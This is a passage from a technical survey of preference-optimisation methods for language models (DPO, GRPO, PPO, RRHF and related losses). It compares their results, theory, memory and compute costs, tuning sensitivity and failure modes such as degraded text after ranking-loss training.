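On Math500, NuminaMath and AlpacaEval, offline DPO improved performance about half as much as online DPO. In mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates was enough to make up the difference. The differences among the refreshed DPO runs and GRPO are mostly within the margin of error. On AMC23, for example, the standard errors are four to five points.

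The open-ended results isolate the effect of sampling better than the mathematics results. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the sampling model in the semi-online and online DPO runs, but kept the original reference model in the offline run. Some of the difference may therefore come from letting the policy move further from its starting point. On open-ended requests, every DPO run kept the same reference model and settings, so the 30-point gap between offline and online DPO is due to the samples.

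Online DPO's eight-point lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval is weaker evidence about the loss functions, because GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, when GPT-4o was the judge. The study also can't show whether GRPO tolerates old samples as well as DPO does. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only online because they knew of no proof that its correction for old samples is valid when every token shares one advantage.

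Fresh responses didn't preserve skills that the training prompts left out. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on open-ended and mathematics prompts together gave a Math500 score of 57.3, close to the result of training on mathematics alone, and slightly improved the open-ended scores.

### When fresh samples help less

A model can learn from its own responses only if some of them are good. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares offline losses with a version of GRPO on grade-school mathematics. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the GRPO version scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used many times the compute. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and about 50% for DPO. The paper attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems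 to produce useful training data, which improved the policy and led to better data.

The same study tried 20 variants of the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. Only SimPO, a variant without a reference model, differed significantly from ordinary DPO, and it did worse. At that scale, changing the offline loss improved results much less than switching to fresh samples, although that switch also changed the loss. But SimPO was the best offline method at 7 billion parameters, so results from small models may not predict which variant will work best on larger ones.

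The reward can also affect which method does better. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that interprets search queries. Its developers compared GRPO with an offline method, DPO on pairs built from group-relative rewards. When the reward combined several components, GRPO showed signs of instability and the offline method did better. With a single reward for search quality, the difference disappeared.

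### Responses missing from the data

An offline ranking loss depends only on the responses in its dataset, but changing their probabilities also changes the probabilities of everything else the model could write. Xu and colleagues show what can go wrong with a case of three possible responses. The reference model gives each of the first two a probability of 0.5 and never writes the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which response 1 beat response 2. If the policy gives these responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

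L = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that produces response 1 in 10% of cases and response 3 in the other 90% therefore has a loss of zero, although nobody has judged response 3. A policy trained with PPO would produce response 1 every time, because giving any probability to response 3 would make the KL penalty infinite.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
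|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues use this example to prove a more general theorem. If PPO perfectly optimises a reward model that fits the preference data as well as possible, every policy it can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that PPO can't produce. DPO can therefore make the same errors about unfamiliar responses that a separate reward model would make, as well as further errors that the KL penalty would have prevented in PPO.

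Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is never infinite. Suppose the reference model gives response 3 a probability of 1% and each of the others 49.5%. The DPO loss still doesn't depend on response 3. But if the policy writes response 3 90% of the time during PPO training, each of those samples incurs a penalty of β · log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5β.

The KL penalty can still be too weak. If the reward model scores response 3 higher than response 1 by 6.1β, the best policy under PPO's objective produces response 3 nine times as often as response 1. With β at 0.1, a scoring error of 0.61 points is enough to cause this. When fresh samples include the unfamiliar response, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it, but the reward model may still score it wrongly.

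The theorem also identifies the policies that minimise the loss, but it doesn't predict which policy training will find. If every response had its own adjustable score, DPO's gradient in the example would raise response 1's score, lower response 2's and leave response 3's unchanged. Response 3's probability would then shrink as response 1's grew. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, so an update meant for one response can also raise the probability of another. Xu and colleagues observed this in small networks with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probabilities of such responses low, although its reward model also overrated some of them.

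*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) studies models that adjust sound settings on request. With a low β, offline DPO failed to keep to the required output format. GRPO followed the format every time, even with β at zero. That setting removed the KL penalty, so what kept GRPO to the format was the reward, which immediately gave −1 to any badly formatted sample.

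Xu and colleagues also measured how much DPO improves when it trains on the model's own responses. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on preferences that put safety before helpfulness. DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, or 71.8% after additional SFT on safe responses from the dataset. They then replaced the dataset's responses with the model's own and had a reward model label them. The share of safe responses rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but the responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

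### When a separate reward model helps

The three-response example depends on missing data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) examines what differences would remain with unlimited data. It compares DPO with a two-stage method that first fits a reward model and then finds the best policy for it. PPO can carry out the second stage, but the theory assumes that this stage succeeds perfectly.

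The answer depends on which functions each network can represent. A small reward model may be unable to represent what people want, and a small policy may be unable to represent the ideal distribution over responses.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
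| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as two-stage training, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

When the policy is too limited to avoid errors, the two-stage method and DPO may produce different policies. The two-stage method finds the available policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty, while DPO finds the one that best predicts the comparisons. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO cannot always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss closer to the original objective.

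Online DPO can beat both offline DPO and two-stage training when the policy and reward model have matching but insufficient capacities. Fresh samples focus that limited capacity on responses the policy actually writes, whereas two-stage training fits its reward model to the reference model's responses.

DPO's advantage with a weak reward model is harder to get in practice. In the theory, DPO learns from true human preferences, including preferences about fresh samples when it runs online. Online training usually labels fresh samples with a reward model instead, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for DPO, so a weak reward model would have harmed DPO as well as GRPO in their experiments.

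Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The two-stage method did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, but worse when they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted.

They argue that a reward model is easier to learn than a DPO policy when data is limited. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy that represents the same preferences has to assign the right probability to each token. The right probability for the first token depends on which continuations are likely and how good they are, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

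Their proof uses two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of the reward model can fall to about k · log(d)/n, while DPO's stays at around d/n or higher. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these bounds are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

This result is weaker for real training than it seems, because the smaller error requires searching for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical when there are many features. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound that falls with the square root of n. That bound is larger than DPO's lower limit at the sample sizes where the limit applies, so it doesn't establish an advantage. Their experiments provide more direct evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards, especially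 when data were scarce.

### Reusing old responses and learning from other models

Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to train a model called Wombat on responses from ChatGPT, an InstructGPT model, LLaMA and Alpaca, with ChatGPT providing the scores. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored a total of 612, compared with 574 for a version of Alpaca trained on ChatGPT's responses with SFT. Wombat still scored well below ChatGPT.

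This success seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs from a much stronger policy barely helped. RRHF's SFT term may explain the difference, because it directly raises the probability of the best response, whereas in their runs the dataset's winning responses became less likely.

Offline data are particularly useful when each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained with DPO on about 21,000 preference pairs, without interacting with its environment during that training. For each task, its developers sampled several attempts from the SFT model and paired each of the two best with each of the two worst.

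PPO and GRPO can reuse old responses only by correcting for how much the policy has changed. Small changes compound over a response, so if each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely. PPO and GRPO correct one token at a time, which keeps each correction small, but a few responses can still dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the response weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For eight responses, it is eight if the weights are equal, but only about 1.8 if one response has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1. Their method lowers the learning rate when this number falls, and training remained stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

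How much staleness does harm varies between studies:

- *Part II* (2025), on the ROLL Flash training system, reports that GRPO matched fully synchronous training at asynchronous ratios of 2 and 8, settings that limit how many versions behind the policy a sample may be.
- *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports lower accuracy for all three algorithms it tests when the number of updates per batch of responses rises from 4 to 16.
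- *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds stable results with 512 to 2,048 updates between refreshes, but worse results when all 4,096 updates use responses from the starting model.

These experiments used different training methods, so they don't establish a common limit. The last experiment's result resembles what Lanchantin and colleagues found for DPO, where occasional refreshes preserved most of the benefit but never refreshing did damage. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more gradual approach, storing past attempts and choosing older ones less often.

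### Getting more from each prompt

GRPO trains on every response in a group, while standard DPO uses only one pair. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use the other responses by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one. This made no substantial difference in mathematics, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to this version of DPO. Larger groups also stopped helping GRPO after eight responses per prompt. Its Math500 score was 55.7 with four responses, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve.

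Longer lists were more useful when responses had graded scores. In the LiPO experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt on a summarisation task. Most losses did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. With eight responses, the reward model rated LiPO-λ's summaries better than the reference summaries 90.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% for DPO on all pairs and 88.3% for the Plackett-Luce loss.

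The results may differ from those in mathematics because a verifier's labels only separate right from wrong, so extra pairs mostly repeat the same distinction. A list of summaries can contain many levels of quality, which LiPO-λ's weights take into account. However, a longer list also requires sampling more responses and labeling more comparisons. The experiment used only offline data, and it doesn't show whether the model learns more from eight responses to one prompt than from two responses to each of four prompts.

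DPO, like GRPO, has no contrast to learn from when the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore skipped about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch of their DPO runs. GRPO gains little from keeping such prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates 190 problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates.

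*COPO* (2025) notes that small models lose a large share of their samples when training discards such prompts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead estimates each prompt's difficulty before sampling and keeps those with an intermediate predicted success rate.

A lack of contrast doesn't fully explain why hard prompts improve slowly. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which uses groups of eight, hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 22% of the hard prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

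When every sampled response is wrong, ranking losses can also use a correct response from another source. Xu and colleagues did this for programming problems, using the dataset's solution as the preferred response whenever the model produced no correct solution. DPO can then learn from a problem that would give GRPO no signal, but the preferred response may be one that the policy would almost never write.

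## Memory, computing time and engineering effort

Training on new responses from the current policy usually improves results, but the policy generates them one token at a time, which often takes longer than training on them. PPO also keeps more models in memory than a ranking loss does. How efficient a method is depends on whether we measure the resources used per update, the resources needed to reach a given reward, or the staff time needed to make it work.

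### Models in memory

A trained model takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen one of the same size. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts 16 bytes per trained parameter in a common setup with the Adam optimiser. Two bytes hold the weight, two its gradient, four a more precise copy of the weight, and eight the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter needs only two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB if training updates it and 14 GB if not. If every model has that size, the totals are:

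| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and KL penalty | Policy | Reward, reference | 140 GB |
| PPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy, value | None | 224 GB |
| PPO with a reward model and KL penalty | Policy, value | Reward, reference | 252 GB |

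Full PPO needs 140 GB more memory than RRHF, and the value model accounts for 112 GB of the difference. Zhao and colleagues put PPO's memory use at four times that of SLiC-HF, but they counted only the weights. With gradients and optimiser data included, the ratio is 2.25. Offline DPO can also train without its reference model in memory, because its responses are fixed and a team can compute the reference probabilities once beforehand.

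These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. When *Unlocking the Critic* froze the value model of a 4-billion-parameter PPO setup, memory use fell by 9.4 GB on each of eight GPUs. The 16-byte rule accounts for 7.0 GB of this, and activations account for the other 2.4 GB.

Generation also needs memory for a cache of earlier tokens. For the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens each need about 34 GB. If generation runs on separate GPUs, they also need their own 14 GB copy of the policy. RRHF needs neither the cache nor the extra copy during training because it samples responses beforehand.

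Adapters nearly remove the difference in memory between PPO and ranking-based fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that modify their effect. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a PPO system that loads one SFT model and adds adapters and output layers to it for the policy, value model and reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 40 million parameters per adapter, this system needs about 15.4 GB, compared with 14.6 GB for RRHF with an adapter. PPO still has to run the large model once for each role, so adapters save much less time than memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) also used LoRA for the policy and value model, and left out PPO with full fine-tuning because of its "extreme cost".

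The value model can also be a small extra output on the policy, which reduces full PPO's memory use to about 140 GB, the same as GRPO. But Zhao and colleagues note that an earlier PPO system for summarisation worked significantly better with separate policy and value networks.

### What one update costs

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a forward and backward pass together take about six. *Unlocking the Critic* counts 16 operations for PPO after generation: two to record the old policy's probabilities, two for the value predictions, six to train the policy and six to train the value model. A reward model and a reference model add two each, for a total of 20. Offline DPO needs eight (six for the policy and two for the reference model) and RRHF needs six.

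The number of updates is a poor guide to a run's computing time, because updates differ so much in size. The PPO runs in *Unlocking the Critic* used 388 GPU-hours for 300 steps of 3.9 million tokens each. A GRPO run in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), also on a 4-billion-parameter model, took 17 to 19 hours on four GPUs for 5,000 steps. The PPO runs therefore used about 1.3 GPU-hours per step, and the GRPO run about 0.015. The GPUs and algorithms also differed, but neither difference explains a 90-fold gap.

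### Why generation takes so long

A model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel during training, but it has to generate them one at a time because each token depends on those before it. A 1,000-token response takes about 1,000 sequential passes through the model, each of which reads all the weights to produce one token per response. *ReaL* (2024) divides a PPO iteration into six model calls, and generation is the only one that repeats the forward pass for every token. Responses also vary in length, and *OPPO* (2025) points out that one long response can delay the whole step.

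In Wei and colleagues' experiments on long terminal tasks, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. The share was smaller in *Unlocking the Critic*, where a PPO step took 582 seconds. The policy update took 160 of those seconds and the value model update took 151, so generation took less than half.

The choice of software also affects computing time. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a library built for generation, generated text with a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. The difference grew with model size.

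### Sampling before or during training

Yuan and colleagues timed RRHF on eight A100 GPUs. Sampling the responses took 4 to 6 hours and training on them took another 4 to 6, for a total of 64 to 96 GPU-hours. An online run, which samples from the current policy during training, took about 30 hours, or 240 GPU-hours. Three separate rounds of sampling and training would take 24 to 36 hours, about as long as the online run. The later rounds added little reward, so most of the improvement came from the first 8 to 12 hours. Faster generation software would probably shorten the online run today.

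Zhao and colleagues compare SLiC-HF with PPO using counts instead of running times. PPO updates two networks at each step, while SLiC-HF updates one. The methods sample similar numbers of summaries, about 1 million for PPO and 800,000 for SLiC-HF. The PPO system they describe updated its policy after every batch of 512, so a million samples required nearly 2,000 rounds of generation, each of which could start only after the previous update. SLiC-HF's samples all come from the same SFT model, so a team with enough GPUs could generate them all at once. SLiC-HF can also process each Reddit post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries.

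Refreshing the samples periodically gives online training part of this freedom. If the sampling model changes only every 100 updates, the system can generate the responses for all 100 in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the speed-up to grow with the interval, though the gain depends on a team's software. *Humanline* (2025) also does not resample at every step in online DPO, because doing so was slower, cost more and gave worse results.

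### Generating and training at the same time

In synchronous training, the generator and trainer take turns, so each is idle while the other runs. Asynchronous training runs both at once on separate GPUs, so the policy learns from responses generated by a slightly older version of itself. Systems such as *DORA* (2026) limit how old that version can be.

Suppose generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40. A synchronous system takes 100 seconds per batch, whereas an asynchronous one can finish a batch every 60 seconds, with the training GPUs idle for 20 of them. Overlapping the two stages can at most double the speed, and only if they take equally long.

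Noukhovitch and colleagues tested asynchronous training with online DPO, using samples one update old. It matched the results of synchronous training while running 25% faster on a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model and about 40% faster on an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. On grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, it ran 68% faster. Part of the summarisation speedup came from generating responses with vLLM, while the synchronous system used the slower training library, so overlapping generation with training doesn't account for all of it.

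Asynchronous training suits some losses better than others. In the same experiments, PPO did best when every sample was fresh, but its results worsened more than online DPO's as the samples got older. Larger policies were less affected by old samples.

Huang and colleagues report a larger gain on a long tool-use task, where their asynchronous method matched synchronous performance in 40% of the time. Overlapping generation with training can at best halve the time, so they presumably also gained from no longer waiting for the longest response in each batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that asynchronous training may also make it easier to spread a run across several data centres, because they can exchange new weights less often.

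### Measured running times

*EPO* (2025) directly compares PPO and GRPO, training a 7-billion-parameter model as an agent in two text-based environments, SciWorld and ALFWorld. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports times for much larger GRPO runs, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports times for much smaller ones.

| Source | Model size | Method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
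|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EPO*, SciWorld | 7B | PPO | 8 H100s | 23 | 184 |
| *EPO*, SciWorld | 7B | GRPO | 8 H100s | 16 | 128 |
| *EPO*, ALFWorld | 7B | PPO | 8 H100s | 23 | 184 |
| *EPO*, ALFWorld | 7B | GRPO | 8 H100s | 18 | 144 |
| *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* | 0.8B | GRPO | 64 H100s | 61 | 3,904 |
| *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* | 9B | GRPO | 64 H100s | 90 | 5,760 |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | 1.5B | GRPO | 2 H100s | 1.4 | 2.8 |
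| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | 1.5B | Offline DPO | 1 H100 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

GRPO took 22% to 30% less time than PPO in *EPO*'s H100 runs. On terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues' GRPO runs used 18% to 29% less compute than PPO at their largest batch size. Freezing the value model in *Unlocking the Critic* shortened each step by 28%. Not training a value model seems to save roughly a quarter of the compute if the number of responses stays the same.

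The details of a system can easily change which method is faster. In a small experiment in *OR Else* (2026), PPO ran faster than GRPO because the GRPO system generated two responses per prompt and kept moving the reward model between the CPU and the GPU.

The number of responses per prompt affects running time more than the value model does. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, doubling it raised GRPO's running time by 78% to 95%. If both methods sample the same number of responses, online DPO should take slightly less time than GRPO because it trains on only two per prompt. If generation takes 80% of GRPO's time with eight responses per prompt, training on only two of them would save at most 15% of the total.

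### When a cheaper update costs more overall

Each update takes less compute without a value model, but training may need many more samples. On Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks, for example, GRPO needed 342 GPU-hours to match a PPO run that took 91. PPO's figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of initial training for the value model, but even with those included, PPO used less than half as much compute. Neither figure includes the CPU time for running the agents' commands, which grows with the number of attempts and so would increase PPO's advantage.

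This result comes from a single training run per setting. The value model's access to the grading tests may not have mattered much. When Wei and colleagues removed similar information in mathematics, the average test score changed by no more than 0.3 points, though they didn't repeat this check on the terminal tasks.

Offline DPO may be unable to reach some scores. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, even the best of the 20 DPO variants averaged only 53.9% on grade-school mathematics with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about four points below GRPO. A team that needs 58% can't use DPO to save compute on each update, at least with that dataset and training recipe. A team that needs only 50% would use the least compute with SFT, which passed that score after 0.23 GPU-hours.

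At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO did slightly worse than DPO and used 6.1 GPU-hours, compared with 0.07 for DPO. The DPO figure covers only training. The model also had to generate its preference pairs, so DPO's total GPU time was higher than 0.07 hours.

When sampling is done offline, extra samples can also bring little gain for the compute they use. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of summaries per post from 8 to 64, SLiC-HF's win rate against human-written summaries rose only from 86.2% to 86.4%.

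In *Unlocking the Critic*, freezing the value model made updates faster and saved 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps, but training that model beforehand had taken 901 GPU-hours. The earlier training also produced the starting policy for the later runs.

### Staff time

Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with the published outputs of an existing PPO model instead of building their own, because they considered PPO hard to implement and tune. A version of SLiC-HF that trains directly on human comparisons takes about as much engineering effort as SFT, and they recommend it for quick experiments.

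Online training needs a system that generates responses, scores them and keeps sending new weights to the generator. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight more for generation. Open-source software now handles much of this work, such as the SkyRL training library and vLLM, which Wei and colleagues used. PPO still requires tuning a second network, for which Wei and colleagues tried two learning rates and two numbers of training passes.

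Tuning hyperparameters takes less computing time with offline methods because every run can use the same samples. At the speeds Yuan and colleagues reported, trying five settings for RRHF would take 24 to 36 hours, including sampling. Five online runs would take 150 hours, and a method that is sensitive to its settings may need more than five.

How much engineering time a compute saving is worth depends on the size of the run. At $3 per GPU-hour, the rate in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, choosing GRPO over PPO for *EPO*'s SciWorld run saves $168, which pays for less than two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The largest GRPO run in the table costs about $17,000, so a 25% saving on it would pay for over a week of work.

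Simple methods can take up staff time too. In the same study, a data-ordering bug made supposedly independent runs of SFT and the offline losses nearly always identical, so all five methods needed retraining at 1.5 billion parameters.

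## Stability, tuning and reward over-optimisation

Training towards a reward can go wrong in three ways. PPO can be so sensitive to settings such as the batch size that it works for one team and fails for another. The text can collapse into repetition or nonsense. The policy can also exploit the reward by writing responses that score higher without being better. Careful tuning helps with the first two problems, but it doesn't correct a flawed reward model, and more effective training may lead the policy to exploit those flaws faster.

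### How much PPO depends on its settings

Xu and colleagues started from a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and made three changes. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. They tested each version on APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests, using a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model. The APPS columns show the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in five attempts. The dialogue column shows the average score a separate reward model gave to responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

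| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. Advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages across each batch, reversed nearly all of that drop. It probably helped because the reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so the raw advantages could vary greatly from batch to batch.

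Xu and colleagues consider larger batches the most important change, but in their results normalisation brought the biggest gain at all three levels of difficulty. The order in which the changes were added may explain part of this, since no run in the table has larger batches without normalisation. In a separate test on a 13-billion-parameter model, performance kept improving as the batch grew.

The last change makes the reference model a moving average of the policy's recent versions, so that it slowly follows the policy. A frozen reference model keeps pulling the policy back towards the SFT model, which hinders training if the SFT model solves few of the problems. With a learned reward model, a moving reference is riskier because it also loosens the limit on how far the policy can drift from the SFT model in total.

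On the programming task, basic PPO ruined the model, while the final version beat SFT by 5.8 points. Beating PPO on such a task is therefore weak evidence for a ranking loss unless the PPO settings suit the task. This objection matters less for dialogue, where basic PPO achieved about 94% of the final version's improvement over SFT. In their comparison with RRHF, Yuan and colleagues ran PPO with settings from the open-source library trlX that were meant for a different 6-billion-parameter model. Their PPO results may understate what the algorithm can do, but perhaps not by much.

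Default settings can still fail on dialogue. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also used trlX's settings on the same kind of dialogue data. PPO's reward began to fall after some training with the 125-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, but was more stable with the 6-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the controller that adjusts the KL penalty during training.

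APA, an alternative to PPO, minimises the squared difference between the policy's log-probability for a token and a target, log π_init + Â/λ, where π_init is the starting policy, Â is the advantage, and λ is the only important setting. APA stayed stable and reached a higher reward than PPO. PPO ran with its default settings in this test, so the result suggests that APA needs less tuning but doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned PPO.

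### Clipping and its replacements

The probability ratio ρ that PPO clips is only a rough measure of how much the policy has changed. Total variation distance is a better measure. It equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over all possible next tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the sampled token.

The usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 can be too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, so the clip removes any further upward push, although only a thousandth of the total probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.90 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83 and keeps its gradient, although 15% of the total probability has moved to other tokens. *BandPO* (2026) therefore replaces the fixed limits with ones that depend on the token's probability.

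Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced the clip with a quadratic penalty. For each token, they maximise

ρ · Â − ( |Â| / 2ε ) · (ρ − 1)²

If the advantage is 1 and ε is 0.2, the push on ρ is 1 at the start, 0.5 when ρ reaches 1.1, and 0 when ρ reaches 1.2. When ρ is 1.5, the push is −1.5, which pulls the probability back down. PPO's clip keeps the push at 1 until ρ reaches 1.2 and then sets it to 0, so PPO's clip never pulls the probability back down.

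One test of the penalty reused each batch of responses up to 16 times while training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. With clipping, GRPO collapsed at eight uses on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models and at 16 on the 7-billion-parameter model. With the penalty, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models collapsed only at 16 uses, and the 3-billion-parameter model did not collapse. The two versions were about equally accurate on the MATH500 test. On grade-school problems, the penalty version did worse at two of the three model sizes, apparently because it more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

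The penalty also reduced exploitation of a learned reward. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RLOO advantages, using either the clip or the penalty.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | IFEval (exact instructions) | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| RLOO with clipping | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
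| RLOO with quadratic penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |

The clipped version's responses grew longer during training, and most of its advantage over SFT on AlpacaEval disappeared after correcting for length. This seems to conflict with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that removing the clip made no meaningful difference. However, the quadratic penalty that replaces the clip also weakens every update inside the permitted range, so some of its benefit may come from smaller steps. Çağatan and colleagues kept the library's default settings for both versions, so they didn't test whether a lower learning rate would have helped the clipped version as much.

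### How ranking losses can damage good text

Ranking losses, like PPO, can make a model worse than its starting point. Wang and colleagues found this in mathematics, and they blame the way these losses lower the probability of poor responses. A wrong solution from a fine-tuned model is usually still grammatical, relevant and partly correct, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of ordinary mathematical writing. The losses do not limit how far this can go.

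They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,000 grade-school problems and had ChatGPT score them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with RRHF, PRO and a new loss of their own. The constrained versions of RRHF and PRO block the gradient through the worse solution's score, so training on each pair raises the better solution's score without directly lowering the worse one's. The ranking column shows how often the trained model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, using new solutions to training problems. Lower perplexity means the model assigned the correct solutions higher probability.

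| Training | Test accuracy | Correct rankings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions | 20.8% | 68.7% | 1.60 |
| RRHF | 7.5% | 87.4% | 1.80 |
| RRHF with constraint | 25.5% | 79.9% | 1.35 |
| PRO | 18.7% | 86.6% | 2.34 |
| PRO with constraint | 25.8% | 80.3% | 1.45 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss, no constraint | 7.0% | 88.9% | 7.81 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss with constraint | 26.1% | 81.4% | 1.37 |

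Without the constraint, the models became much better at telling good solutions from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. One such model answered a question about melted crayons by repeating "1.50" and "24 pieces" until its output ended. RRHF also harmed larger models, cutting the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 30.3% to 13.4%.

RRHF's ranking loss stops contributing a gradient for a pair once the better response's length-normalised log-probability matches the worse one's, but accuracy still fell below that of the SFT model. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the ranking gradient by 0.1, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 18.8%, which was still lower than SFT.

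The constraint in their own loss lets a worse solution's score fall somewhat, but starts raising it again if it drops too far below the lowest score among the better solutions. Protecting only the lowest-ranked solutions was much less effective, with an accuracy of 12.6%. Qu and colleagues' listwise losses instead limit the damage by pushing less as each response approaches its target share.

The constraint clearly prevents damage, but it's less clear that the ranking loss then adds anything. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates the best sampled solutions, reached 25.1% on the same problems. The model trained with the best constrained loss scored only one percentage point higher, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

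Wang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO by analysing its gradient, which also lowers the probability of the worse response. A small β weakens this effect, but it also weakens the increase in the better response's probability. They didn't train a model with DPO, but Xu and colleagues did, and their model ended up writing meaningless fragments of code on the CodeContests programming problems.

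### When the preferred response becomes less likely

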